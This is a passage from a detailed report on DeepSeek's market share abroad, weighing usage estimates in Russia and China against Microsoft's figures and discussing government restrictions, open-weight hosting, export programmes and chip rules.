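American law only partly explains which countries OpenAI and Google leave out. Both companies are subject to the same sanctions, yet OpenAI supports its API in Afghanistan and Google's developer list omits the country. The United States ended its general sanctions programme against Syria in mid-2025, but a year later neither company had added it. The lists must therefore also reflect each company's own judgement about risk and cost.

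The six countries also differ in what else stands between their people and an American assistant:

| Country | DeepSeek market share | Barriers besides the companies' own lists |
|---|---|---|
| China | 89% | The government blocks ChatGPT and requires public AI services to register |
| Belarus | 56% | US sanctions on particular banks and companies, and export controls |
| Cuba | 49% | US embargo, with exceptions for some internet services; few people have cards that work abroad |
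| Russia | 43% | US sanctions on major banks, and export controls; Russian-issued Visa and Mastercard cards do not work abroad |
| Iran | 25% | US embargo, with exceptions for some internet services; no access to the main card networks; heavy state filtering of the internet |
| Syria | 23% | Few working links to foreign banks, even after sanctions eased |

The Chinese government would block ChatGPT even if OpenAI offered it there. In Cuba, an American company would first have to decide whether a chatbot falls under the embargo's exceptions, and it might decide that such a small, poor market doesn't justify the cost of legal advice. DeepSeek does not have to follow American sanctions in the same way, and its free app requires no foreign bank card.

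### Russia

Russians can use DeepSeek without a VPN, but it has strong Russian competitors. The search company Yandex offers an assistant called Alice, and the state-controlled bank Sber offers GigaChat. In June 2026 the digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, said Alice was well ahead and that Google's Gemini had overtaken DeepSeek for second place, according to Интерфакс's *Шадаев назвал Алису лидером среди ИИ-ассистентов в России* (2026).

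Alice also ranked first in two Russian estimates for September 2026. The research company Mediascope measured each service's monthly users, as reported in Sostav's *Аудитория нейросетей в России выросла более чем в два раза* (2026). Geoboost, which tracks how brands appear in AI answers, estimated weekly users, as reported in Sostav's *Почти 50 млн россиян еженедельно пользуются нейросетями* (2026).

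| Assistant | Monthly users, share of people over 12 (Mediascope) | Weekly users (geoboost) |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 48% | 30.9 million |
| ChatGPT | Not reported | 8.2 million |
| DeepSeek | 11% | 6.1 million |
| GigaChat | 5% | 5.7 million |

The sources disagree about second place, probably because foreign assistants are hard to measure in Russia. People can reach ChatGPT through a VPN or through intermediaries, such as bots in messaging apps that relay questions to it. Mediascope counted only the services' own sites and apps. Geoboost tried to correct for channels that the usual measurements miss.

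Both estimates are hard to reconcile with Microsoft's figure of 43% for DeepSeek. Mediascope found that 55% of Russians over 12 used some AI service, so about one in five AI users used DeepSeek. The share was about one in eight in geoboost's weekly figures.

Some of the difference may reflect change over time, since Microsoft's figure is for late 2025 and the Russian AI audience more than doubled in the year to September 2026. Microsoft may also have missed much of Alice's use. Nikita Khudov, geoboost's chief executive, told Sostav that Alice owes its reach to being built into Yandex's search and browser. Microsoft's Windows data might not record that use as a visit to an AI service. VPNs could also distort the share. If Microsoft locates users by their internet address, a Russian who reaches ChatGPT through a Dutch server would be counted in the Netherlands for those visits, but in Russia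 when she visits DeepSeek without a VPN.

The figures would also differ if Microsoft measured activity rather than people. Geoboost estimated that Alice's users make 5.3 requests a week, while ChatGPT's users worldwide send 25 messages. If Russians used DeepSeek and ChatGPT at ChatGPT's worldwide rate and GigaChat at Alice's rate, DeepSeek would have about 28% of the activity on these four services, still well below 43%.

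But Microsoft may have underestimated the number of DeepSeek users in Russia. Its figures imply about 3.4 for every 100 working-age people in late 2025, whereas Mediascope found 11 for every 100 people over 12 in September 2026. Rapid growth between those dates cannot explain the whole difference, because Mediascope's total for AI use a year earlier would have been somewhat below 27%, while Microsoft's was 8%. DeepSeek may therefore have had a smaller share of a much larger Russian market than Microsoft estimated.

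Alice also has more users than DeepSeek worldwide. Российская газета's *Алиса обошла DeepSeek, Grok и Perplexity в рейтинге Andreessen Horowitz* (2026) reports that Yandex's apps with Alice ranked above DeepSeek by monthly users in an October ranking by Andreessen Horowitz, an American investment firm with a stake in OpenAI. The ranking may overstate Alice's use if it counts people who open a Yandex app only to search.

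### What Russian officials say about foreign models

Shadaev seemed fairly relaxed about DeepSeek. He described it and Gemini as competitors close behind Alice that kept Yandex "mobilised", though he added that the state should support Russia's own companies. Interfax also reported that day that Russia would create a national assistant based on Gosuslugi, its public services website.

Russian lawmakers considered a stricter AI bill, but the final version did not require Russian models in every information system, according to Кодачигов's *В России отказались от запрета зарубежных нейросетей* (2026) in the newspaper Izvestia. Foreign AI already used in sensitive systems could stay until 2032 if all the data remained in Russia, and businesses could otherwise choose their own technology. But the government would decide where only "sovereign" or "national" models were allowed, according to Интерфакс-Россия's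 *Правительство определит случаи обязательного применения только российских моделей ИИ* (2026). CNews' *Как в России будут регулировать искусственный интеллект для поддержки духовно-нравственных ценностей* (2026) reported that the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the law in July.

The condition about data resembles the Australian state of Victoria's exception for models run on government systems. A Russian agency could meet the condition by running DeepSeek's weights on a Russian server, but not by using the DeepSeek app.

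Russian companies already run Chinese models this way. Use of these models on Russia's largest cloud platforms grew sharply in 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026), which cites the newspaper Kommersant. One provider, MTS Web Services, said its customers used 400 billion tokens from Chinese models in the first half of the year, 11 times as many as in all of 2025. Its separate figures for Qwen, GLM and Kimi total about 434 billion, so at least one figure must be wrong or cover something different.

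In Russia, Alibaba's Qwen was more popular than DeepSeek or any other Chinese model on the MTS platform. On Yandex's developer platform, Qwen accounted for 21.2% of token use and DeepSeek for 13.5%. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models accounted for 7.5%, even though OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia.

### Competition inside China

The Chinese government keeps ChatGPT out, but DeepSeek still competes with Doubao, Qwen, Kimi and other domestic assistants, so an 89% share of the Chinese market would be surprising. QuestMobile, a Chinese research firm, estimated that in September 2025 about 172 million people used the Doubao app and about 145 million used DeepSeek's. By that estimate, DeepSeek could not have had 89% of the users, because Doubao had more.

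The most likely explanation is that Microsoft did not count Doubao, which is missing from its researchers' published list of AI services. A rough calculation supports this. Microsoft's figures imply 14.5 DeepSeek users for every 100 working-age people in China. The country has about 970 million people aged 15 to 64, so that would be about 141 million users, close to QuestMobile's count.

The match suggests that Microsoft's figure for DeepSeek users in China may be about right and that its total for the market is far too small. If so, Microsoft's figure for AI use in China would also be too low. But the match could be a coincidence, because the two companies use very different methods.

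Counts of DeepSeek's app users leave out some of the people in China who use its models. Tencent, the owner of WeChat, added DeepSeek's R1 model to its Yuanbao assistant in early 2025, and people who use R1 there are counted as Tencent users.

The 2025 figures are also a poor guide to the current market. Alibaba relaunched its consumer assistant under the Qwen name only in November 2025, and AsiaOne reported that by August 2026 DeepSeek was trying to regain ground on its Chinese rivals.

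### Preference and lack of choice

Government policy can explain why Chinese assistants dominate in China, where people cannot easily use ChatGPT, but not why some users choose DeepSeek over Chinese alternatives such as Doubao. Those users presumably like DeepSeek better for at least some tasks, unless it came preinstalled on their phones.

Russia is a better test because people there use both permitted and unsupported assistants. Geoboost estimates that ChatGPT has about a third more weekly users than DeepSeek, even though it is harder to access and almost impossible to pay for with a Russian card. Many Russians evidently want ChatGPT enough to work around these barriers, and some DeepSeek users would probably switch if the barriers disappeared. But Alice is free, in Russian and already in the browser, so people who use DeepSeek have chosen it over an easy alternative.

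Developers on Yandex's platform have a more equal choice because they can rent Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss there. They use DeepSeek more than OpenAI's open models and less than Qwen. This comparison does not include OpenAI's best models, which are not open.

Much less is known about Cuba, Iran and Syria. Even if Microsoft's shares are right, about half of AI assistant use in Cuba and three quarters in Iran went to something other than DeepSeek. Some of it was probably ChatGPT through VPNs, but Microsoft's figures do not show how much. If OpenAI added Syria to its list of supported countries and DeepSeek's share there then fell from 23% towards the level in Ethiopia or Uganda, that would suggest that much of the 23% was due to lack of choice.

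### Whether open models extend Chinese influence

Microsoft wrote that open-source AI can be a tool for "extending Chinese influence in areas where Western platforms cannot easily operate". It cites only Quansah's Carnegie essay about DeepSeek in Africa for this. But OpenAI and Google officially offer services across most of Africa, so the essay is weak support for a claim about places they cannot easily reach.

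Microsoft's market shares do not support the claim about openness either. They measure use of DeepSeek's chatbot, which would work the same way in Cuba if the company had never published its weights. The Russian cloud figures are better evidence, because open weights allowed Russian companies to run Qwen and DeepSeek in their own data centres. But open weights also allowed them to run gpt-oss, which is made by the American company OpenAI. Openness helps any country whose companies publish good models, and in 2026 Chinese companies were publishing more of the popular ones.

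Juan Lavista Ferres, chief data scientist at Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, said in the ClickOrlando story that DeepSeek answers political questions very differently from American models, which "can have an influence on the world". American government tests support the claim that the answers differ. Showing that they influence what people believe would require evidence that users ask such questions and change their minds, and Microsoft offers none. The audience may also be small, since Microsoft's figures imply about three DeepSeek users for every 100 working-age Cubans.

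Influence could also mean that people come to depend on a Chinese supplier, which is a real concern with the app. Сизов reports that in November 2026 DeepSeek began to limit daily use and stopped letting people continue chats that had been inactive for more than seven days, because it lacked computing power. It also cut the maximum length of a single message to about 40,000 characters. A user in Havana who reaches the daily limit has fewer alternatives than one in Toronto, who can open ChatGPT. Nothing suggests that Beijing ordered these limits, but they show how much control DeepSeek has over people who rely on its servers.

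China has much less power over users who have downloaded the weights. The Moscow Times describes the growth of Chinese models as a sign of Russia's increasing technological reliance on China. Russian companies would suffer if Chinese developers stopped publishing new models, but they could keep running the copies they already have.

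## What the restrictions and the spread do to the market

None of the main Australian, German or American measures stops a private person from using DeepSeek at home. They differ in most other ways.

| Measure | Who must obey | What it covers | Legal ground | Effect on private users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's direction, February 2025 | Nearly all federal departments and agencies | DeepSeek's app, web service and other products; probably not open models on an agency's own machines | Protective Security Policy Framework | None |
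| Berlin's notice, June 2025 | Nobody; Apple and Google only had to consider it | The app | EU privacy law, through the Digital Services Act | None, because both companies refused |
| Orders in Texas, New York and Virginia, early 2025 | State employees, and in Virginia some contractors | Mainly DeepSeek's own app | Governors' executive powers | None, except on some state networks |
| US federal order, July 2026 | Civilian agencies, and contractors on federal work | The app, the API and probably DeepSeek models on American servers | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | None directly |

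Only the Berlin notice was aimed at the general public, and it failed. The official reasons also vary. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, cited both censorship and foreign surveillance, according to Inside Government Contracts' *U.S. Federal and States Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). The Berlin complaint did not concern censorship.

The federal order can affect companies outside government. Under the 2020 rules for the 2018 Act, published on GovInfo, an order requires removing a product from a non-federal system only if it applies to a federal contractor or subcontractor. An exclusion order may apply to suppliers at any level of the government's supply chain, and a removal order may cover systems that contractors run for an agency, as Inside Government Contracts explains. A small software company may therefore have to follow the DeepSeek order if its customer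 sells to the Department of Agriculture.

### Whether the bans explain low use in the West

EMARKETER's *DeepSeek is reshaping AI adoption in the developing world*, a market research briefing, links DeepSeek's low use in North America and much of Europe to the security concerns that led governments and companies to restrict it. The timing weakens this explanation, at least in the United States, because Microsoft found low use there in the second half of 2025, before the federal order of July 2026.

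The bans also cover too few people to change the market much. The US government has roughly two million civilian employees, about 1% of Americans of working age. Microsoft estimated that 31.3% of working-age Americans used AI in early 2026. If all of those employees started using DeepSeek, its share of American AI users would rise by about three percentage points. Including state employees would raise this figure, but many of them work in states without a ban, and all of them can use the app at home.

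Public evidence of how the restrictions affected downloads is patchy, and daily counts from before and after each measure would be more conclusive. In Australia, the app was still first in Apple's free chart on the morning after the federal direction, but that is only one day's ranking and does not show how many people opened the app. In Germany, Apple and Google never removed the app, so Kamp's notice could have reduced downloads only by worrying people.

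South Korea is a better test because new users could not download the app from Korean stores for about ten weeks in early 2025. The app returned in April, but Microsoft found very little use of DeepSeek there in the second half of the year. The suspension may have kept DeepSeek from gaining users when it was most famous. South Korea also restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February, according to The Korea Times.

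But Microsoft offers another explanation for South Korea. It reports that ChatGPT use there surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than earlier models, and that the share of people using AI rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025. If that is right, DeepSeek returned to a market where a rival had just greatly improved.

Italy, where the regulator's block was still in force in January 2026, would be useful to compare with Spain, which has no such block, but Microsoft did not publish an exact DeepSeek share for either country.

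Any comparison of this kind needs a country without a ban, because use of an app can fall sharply for other reasons. In China, which had not restricted the app, DeepSeek lost 15.9% of its monthly users in July 2026, according to Xsignal data reported in *AI App月报* (杜 and 罗, 2026). This was its largest monthly fall of the year, about 26 million people. Some of the fall may be due to the school holidays, since a study app from ByteDance lost 40% of its users in the same month. A similar fall in Germany after June 2025 would have looked like an effect of the Berlin notice.

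### Whether people already had an assistant they liked

Microsoft attributes low use of DeepSeek in Israel and South Korea to established alternatives that already met people's needs. The same could be true of most rich countries. By late 2025, 36.9% of working-age Australians and 28.6% of working-age Germans used AI. ChatGPT had been available to them for free for two years before R1 came out, so those satisfied with it had little reason to install another assistant.

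But many people did change assistants or add a second one, which habit alone can't explain. ChatGPT's share of the world market was above 50% before January 2026 and fell to 46.4% by the end of May, according to figures from the analytics company Sensor Tower reported in 凤凰网's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026). Google's Gemini had reached 27.7% and Claude 10.3%. Hale (2026) points out in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that ChatGPT still had over a billion monthly users.

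DeepSeek did not benefit in the same way. Its share was below 5%, as were those of Grok, Perplexity and Meta AI. Gemini had the advantage of Google's search engine and Android phones, and Claude was popular for work. DeepSeek's early advantage, a free reasoning model, had not lasted, and people using a free chatbot do not pay the API price, so they do not notice that DeepSeek's is low.

Distrust may explain part of the difference between DeepSeek and Gemini. Private users and employers may treat a ban on officials using DeepSeek as a warning, and some governments wanted them to. Australia encouraged power and telecoms companies to copy its rule, and Microsoft barred its staff from using DeepSeek. The direct effect of the bans looks small, but the indirect effect is unknown without a survey asking people why they stopped using the app.

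### A world market that leaves out most of China

Sensor Tower's figures are useful for judging DeepSeek's position abroad because they seem to omit most Chinese use. ChatGPT's 1.1 billion monthly users were 46.4% of the total, which implies about 2.4 billion users overall, though people who use several assistants are probably counted more than once. DeepSeek's share was below 5%, or fewer than about 120 million users.

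Xsignal counted 139 million DeepSeek users in China alone in July, even after the sharp fall. It also found that ByteDance's assistant, Doubao, had more than 500 million monthly users in each of the five months to July. That would put Doubao third in the world, ahead of Claude, which has 245 million. Yet 凤凰网 lists Claude third and does not mention Doubao. Differences between Xsignal's and Sensor Tower's methods can hardly explain the omission of such a large assistant. The most likely explanation is that Sensor Tower measures little of the Chinese market, where Google's app store does not operate.

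The "world" share is therefore closer to a share of the world outside China, and DeepSeek is one of several small assistants there. Microsoft's high DeepSeek shares for Belarus and Cuba are consistent with this, since both countries are small. Russia is larger, but Mediascope's estimate that 11% of people over 12 use DeepSeek there still amounts to fewer than 15 million people.

People also seem to spend less time with the smaller assistants. The three largest have 84.4% of users, and 凤凰网 reports that the top three account for 89% of time spent in assistant apps. If these are the same three, the average user of a smaller assistant spends about a third less time with it than the average user of the leaders. Because total use is growing quickly, a small assistant can gain users while its share stays flat or falls. Sensor Tower (2026) projected that time spent in generative AI apps would more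 than double in a year.

### DeepSeek models on Western servers

None of these figures include a German company that uses a DeepSeek model through an American cloud. The company's staff may never install the app, and DeepSeek may not know they use its model. DeepSeek's models can spread this way even in countries where few people use its chatbot.

The MIT licence lets other companies host the models without paying DeepSeek, and ModelIndex.ai listed 31 providers of V4.1-Flash in October 2026. But the number of providers does not show how much people use the models, since one large cloud could handle more requests than the other 30 combined. Downloads are also a poor measure, because one company may download a model once and serve a million customers, while another user may download it five times and never run it. The hosts' own counts of tokens by model would show usage. Some Russian clouds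 gave such figures to the press in 2026, and they showed Qwen ahead of DeepSeek.

Western hosting changes who earns money from DeepSeek's models. A company in Munich that buys a billion output tokens a month through DeepSeek's API pays DeepSeek $600 at the off-peak price. If it buys them from Morph, a cheaper host, it pays Morph $424 and DeepSeek receives nothing. A restriction that moves customers from DeepSeek's API to an American host therefore protects their data and reduces DeepSeek's revenue, but the customers still use a Chinese model.

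### What the third-party clause may change

The American federal order could discourage this arrangement because it covers products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order binds only agencies and their contractors, but software companies usually sell one product to many customers. Suppose a company sells its email program to 200 customers, one of them a federal agency, and the program runs V4.1-Flash on a server in Virginia. The company can keep a separate version for the agency, stop selling to the agency or replace the model for everyone.

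Replacing the model may well be the cheapest option. At a billion output tokens a month, the company spends $600 on output. A model that cost ten times as much would add $5,400 a month, which is probably less than the cost of an engineer to maintain a second version. At a hundred billion tokens, the extra cost would be $540,000 a month, and a separate version would make more sense. So the clause is most likely to drive DeepSeek out of small and medium-sized products, even for customers with no connection to the government.

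There is little evidence yet to test this prediction. The ModelIndex.ai list dates from 8 October, and the department did not make the order public until 19 October, according to TechSpot. A later list with far fewer American hosts would support the prediction. The clause is also hard to enforce because, as Udinmwen notes, an agency often can't tell which model a product uses. Some suppliers may not disclose it.

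### Free and cheap offers in poorer countries

OpenAI and Google have tried to remove the price advantage that helped DeepSeek in poorer countries. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced a cheaper plan in India, ChatGPT Go, at 399 rupees a month, then less than $5. In November it began offering a free year of the plan there. Google and the Indian phone company Jio offered many of Jio's customers 18 free months of Google's paid AI plan. Google has also given a free year to university students in several African countries, including Kenya and Nigeria.

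These offers weaken EMARKETER's argument that cost is deciding which assistant people use in emerging markets, and that DeepSeek grew where paid tools were too expensive. A student in Nairobi could use ChatGPT's free version before any of these offers, and she could have had Google's paid plan free for a year. Price probably matters more to developers, who pay for every request.

American companies can also afford to give more away. 凤凰网 reports Sensor Tower's estimate that consumers would spend more than $4.2 billion in AI apps in the first half of 2026, up from $1.83 billion a year earlier. Spending in Asia lags behind spending in North America and Europe. American companies can in effect use subscriptions in Toronto and Paris to pay for free users in Lagos. DeepSeek's app has no subscription, so the company needs money from its API or its investors to support free users.

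Better language support may bring in more new users than a lower price. Microsoft credits AI's better performance in local languages for much of the growth in Asia, which had 12 of the 15 economies where AI use grew fastest between early 2025 and early 2026. No African country was among the 15. Microsoft points to rising scores on a multiple-choice test in 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, but a model can score well on such a test and still write awkward Swahili. If language quality persuades people to start using AI, DeepSeek's best chance in Africa may depend on developers such as Qhala and EqualyzAI, who adapt models to local languages.

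Free offers cannot help OpenAI in Russia, Cuba or Iran, where it does not offer ChatGPT at all.

### Whether DeepSeek still leads the Chinese assistants abroad

In China, DeepSeek is no longer close to first. 杜 and 罗 give Xsignal's figures for July 2026:

| App | Company | Monthly users | Change from June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | ByteDance | 529 million | +0.2% |
| Quark | Alibaba | 192 million | −3.0% |
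| Qianwen, Alibaba's main Qwen assistant | Alibaba | 177 million | −14.6% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 139 million | −15.9% |
| Kimi | Moonshot | 42 million | +62.0% |

Kimi was still much smaller than DeepSeek, but it gained about 16 million users in the month that Moonshot released its K3 model. Moonshot couldn't keep up with demand, so on 19 July it stopped taking new consumer subscriptions and reserved its computing power for people who had already paid.

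DeepSeek is probably still the best-known Chinese chatbot abroad. It is the only Chinese assistant named in 凤凰网's account of the world market and in the Russian estimates from Mediascope and geoboost. But this evidence is thin, because these sources list well-known names rather than ranking every assistant. ByteDance also offers its assistant outside China under different names, so its total is easy to overlook.

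Among developers outside China, Qwen is more likely than DeepSeek to be the leading Chinese model. It was ahead of DeepSeek on two Russian cloud platforms, its models have more than 150,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, and the best-documented African language project started with it. If a ministry banned only DeepSeek's products, its programmers could still use Qwen, which many of them already preferred.

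### The American AI Exports Program

The US government has also begun to compete for foreign customers directly. In April 2026 the Commerce Department invited companies to propose "full-stack" AI packages that American officials would promote abroad. One aim of the programme, according to the department's notice in the Federal Register (2026), is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI developed by America's adversaries.

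Companies apply as a group, led by an American firm. Their package must offer all five of the following, although a buyer may take only some of them:

- chips, servers, cloud services and other hardware
- systems for preparing data
- AI models
- security for those models
- applications for a particular use, such as farming or health care

The hardware should normally be at least 51% American by value. The model's owner should normally be at least 51% American too, but the department makes an exception for open weights. An American company that provides the deployment, security and support may build a package on an allied country's open model. The department will not accept an open-weight model if its developer is based in, or has a majority owner from, a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China.

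An American cloud company can therefore sell access to DeepSeek's models to a business in Nairobi, but it could not offer them to the Kenyan government as part of an official American package. It could offer OpenAI's gpt-oss or Google's Gemma instead. It is less clear whether R1-1776, Perplexity's retrained version of R1, would qualify, since DeepSeek developed the original and the notice does not specify how much retraining would make a model American.

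Successful groups may get official advocacy, help with export licences and referrals for financing, but the department guarantees neither this help nor a contract. It said a proposal would generally be stronger if it targeted a market where the buyer was choosing between American technology and rival technology from a country of concern. That describes much of Africa, where Huawei sells computing power together with DeepSeek's models.

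The programme is better suited to a ministry or a bank than to the people in Microsoft's figures. Individual users, such as a shopkeeper in Kampala, do not buy data centres, and nothing in the notice makes chatbots cheaper for them. The programme may not suit small start-ups either. JibuDocs spent about $25,000 on its whole system and chose Chinese models because they were cheap to adapt. An official package might help such a company if it put more computing power in Kenya at a reasonable price, but the notice sets no price targets.

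The department accepted proposals until 30 June and planned to decide on each within 60 days of finding it complete. On that timetable, it would have finished deciding by about late September, too recently for a foreign government to have bought a package and started using it.

### The November rule on remote chips

Chinese laboratories need advanced chips both to train models and to answer users' questions. American export controls have limited the chips that companies can ship to China, but a Chinese company could rent Nvidia chips in a data centre in another country and use them over the internet.

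A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to limit this by requiring a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The bureau that issued it had gone months without adding any company to its trade blacklist. The rule does not require the bureau to name DeepSeek.

If Chinese companies lose this access, they will have to train models more slowly or limit their users, because both training and serving users take up chips. Moonshot had already turned away new subscribers in July because it lacked computing power, four months before the rule took effect.

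DeepSeek may face the same choice, though it is unclear how much computing power it rents abroad. It was already short of computing power in November, when it limited daily use of its app. Larger companies have more room to adapt. Alibaba's capital spending rose 75% in the second quarter of 2026, to 67.7 billion yuan, and Tencent's rose 176%, to 52.8 billion. Both said most of the increase was for AI infrastructure, according to 杜 and 罗. The rule could therefore weaken DeepSeek and Moonshot compared with Alibaba, whose Qwen models are at least as popular with foreign developers.

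The rule should have much less effect on the use of DeepSeek's published weights, because an American or Kenyan host that runs V4.1-Flash for local customers is not supplying computing power to a Chinese company. If DeepSeek's own app becomes slower or more limited, some of its users might move to these hosts. But if DeepSeek trained new models more slowly, the hosts would have fewer of them to offer.

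How strictly the bureau applies the rule will matter as much as the rule's text, because the bureau can grant licences and must decide how much computing power counts as significant. Data centres in poorer countries could lose Chinese customers who help pay for them, and Huawei could offer those data centres its own chips.

### The dispute over a divided market

Supporters of the restrictions argue that governments hold information a foreign intelligence agency would want, and that they cannot get it back once an official has typed it into a chatbot. Governor Abbott of Texas called DeepSeek "data-harvesting AI" when he banned it. The argument does not depend on proof that China has read anyone's chats, because DeepSeek stores the text in China, where the law lets the state ask for it, and an agency loses little by using another assistant. The case is strong for government work, and the evidence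 about DeepSeek's app and servers supports it.

The restrictions do less to protect everyone else. None of the measures in the table would stop someone in Sydney or Houston from sending her medical history to DeepSeek. Supporters of the restrictions also want to avoid dependence on a Chinese supplier. That dependence is a risk for people who rely on the app, as DeepSeek's new limits on daily use show. A company that has its own copy of the model's weights does not face the same risk, but the American order probably still covers it.

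Other critics argue that the United States is defending government offices at home while China wins customers in the developing world. Developers learn the tools they can afford, build products on them and teach others to use them. By the time American companies offer something as cheap, these developers may have little reason to change. EMARKETER makes a similar commercial argument, that the assistants people can afford and reach will shape what they see before security or trust becomes a deciding factor.

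This criticism has some support in Kenya, where developers described saving large sums with Chinese models. But bans on officials using DeepSeek, such as Australia's, did not lead Kenyan start-ups to choose it. About six in seven AI users in Ethiopia and Uganda were using something other than DeepSeek in late 2025, and American companies were competing hard for students and phone customers. The criticism applies better to decisions that make American technology scarce or expensive abroad, such as the chip limits that the Trump administration dropped in 2025. OpenAI did not offer its service where DeepSeek's share was highest, and lifting the bans on DeepSeek would not change that.

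Others doubt that the market is dividing. People in most African countries can choose between ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek on the same phone. The Nigerian company Curacel uses Chinese and Western models for different jobs. American cloud providers sell DeepSeek's models, and Russian ones sell OpenAI's open models. Even in Russia, where ChatGPT faces barriers, more people seem to use it each week than DeepSeek. The share that ChatGPT lost in 2026 went mainly to two other American companies.

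This most accurately describes what ordinary users do outside China. China is an exception, where one assistant has more than 500 million users but hardly appears in figures for the rest of the world. Governments are also starting to divide as buyers. American agencies must remove DeepSeek, the Commerce Department will not promote packages that contain Chinese open models, and the Russian government can decide where officials may use only Russian models. These purchasing rules move away from the cooperation on AI between Washington and Beijing that some researchers want, as mentioned in *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies* (Gonzalez, 2026).

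Government rules could eventually divide private users too if suppliers found it too expensive to maintain separate products. A software company that sells to both the US government and a Kenyan bank might remove DeepSeek's models from all its products. A Kenyan supplier with no American customers could keep using whichever model was cheapest.
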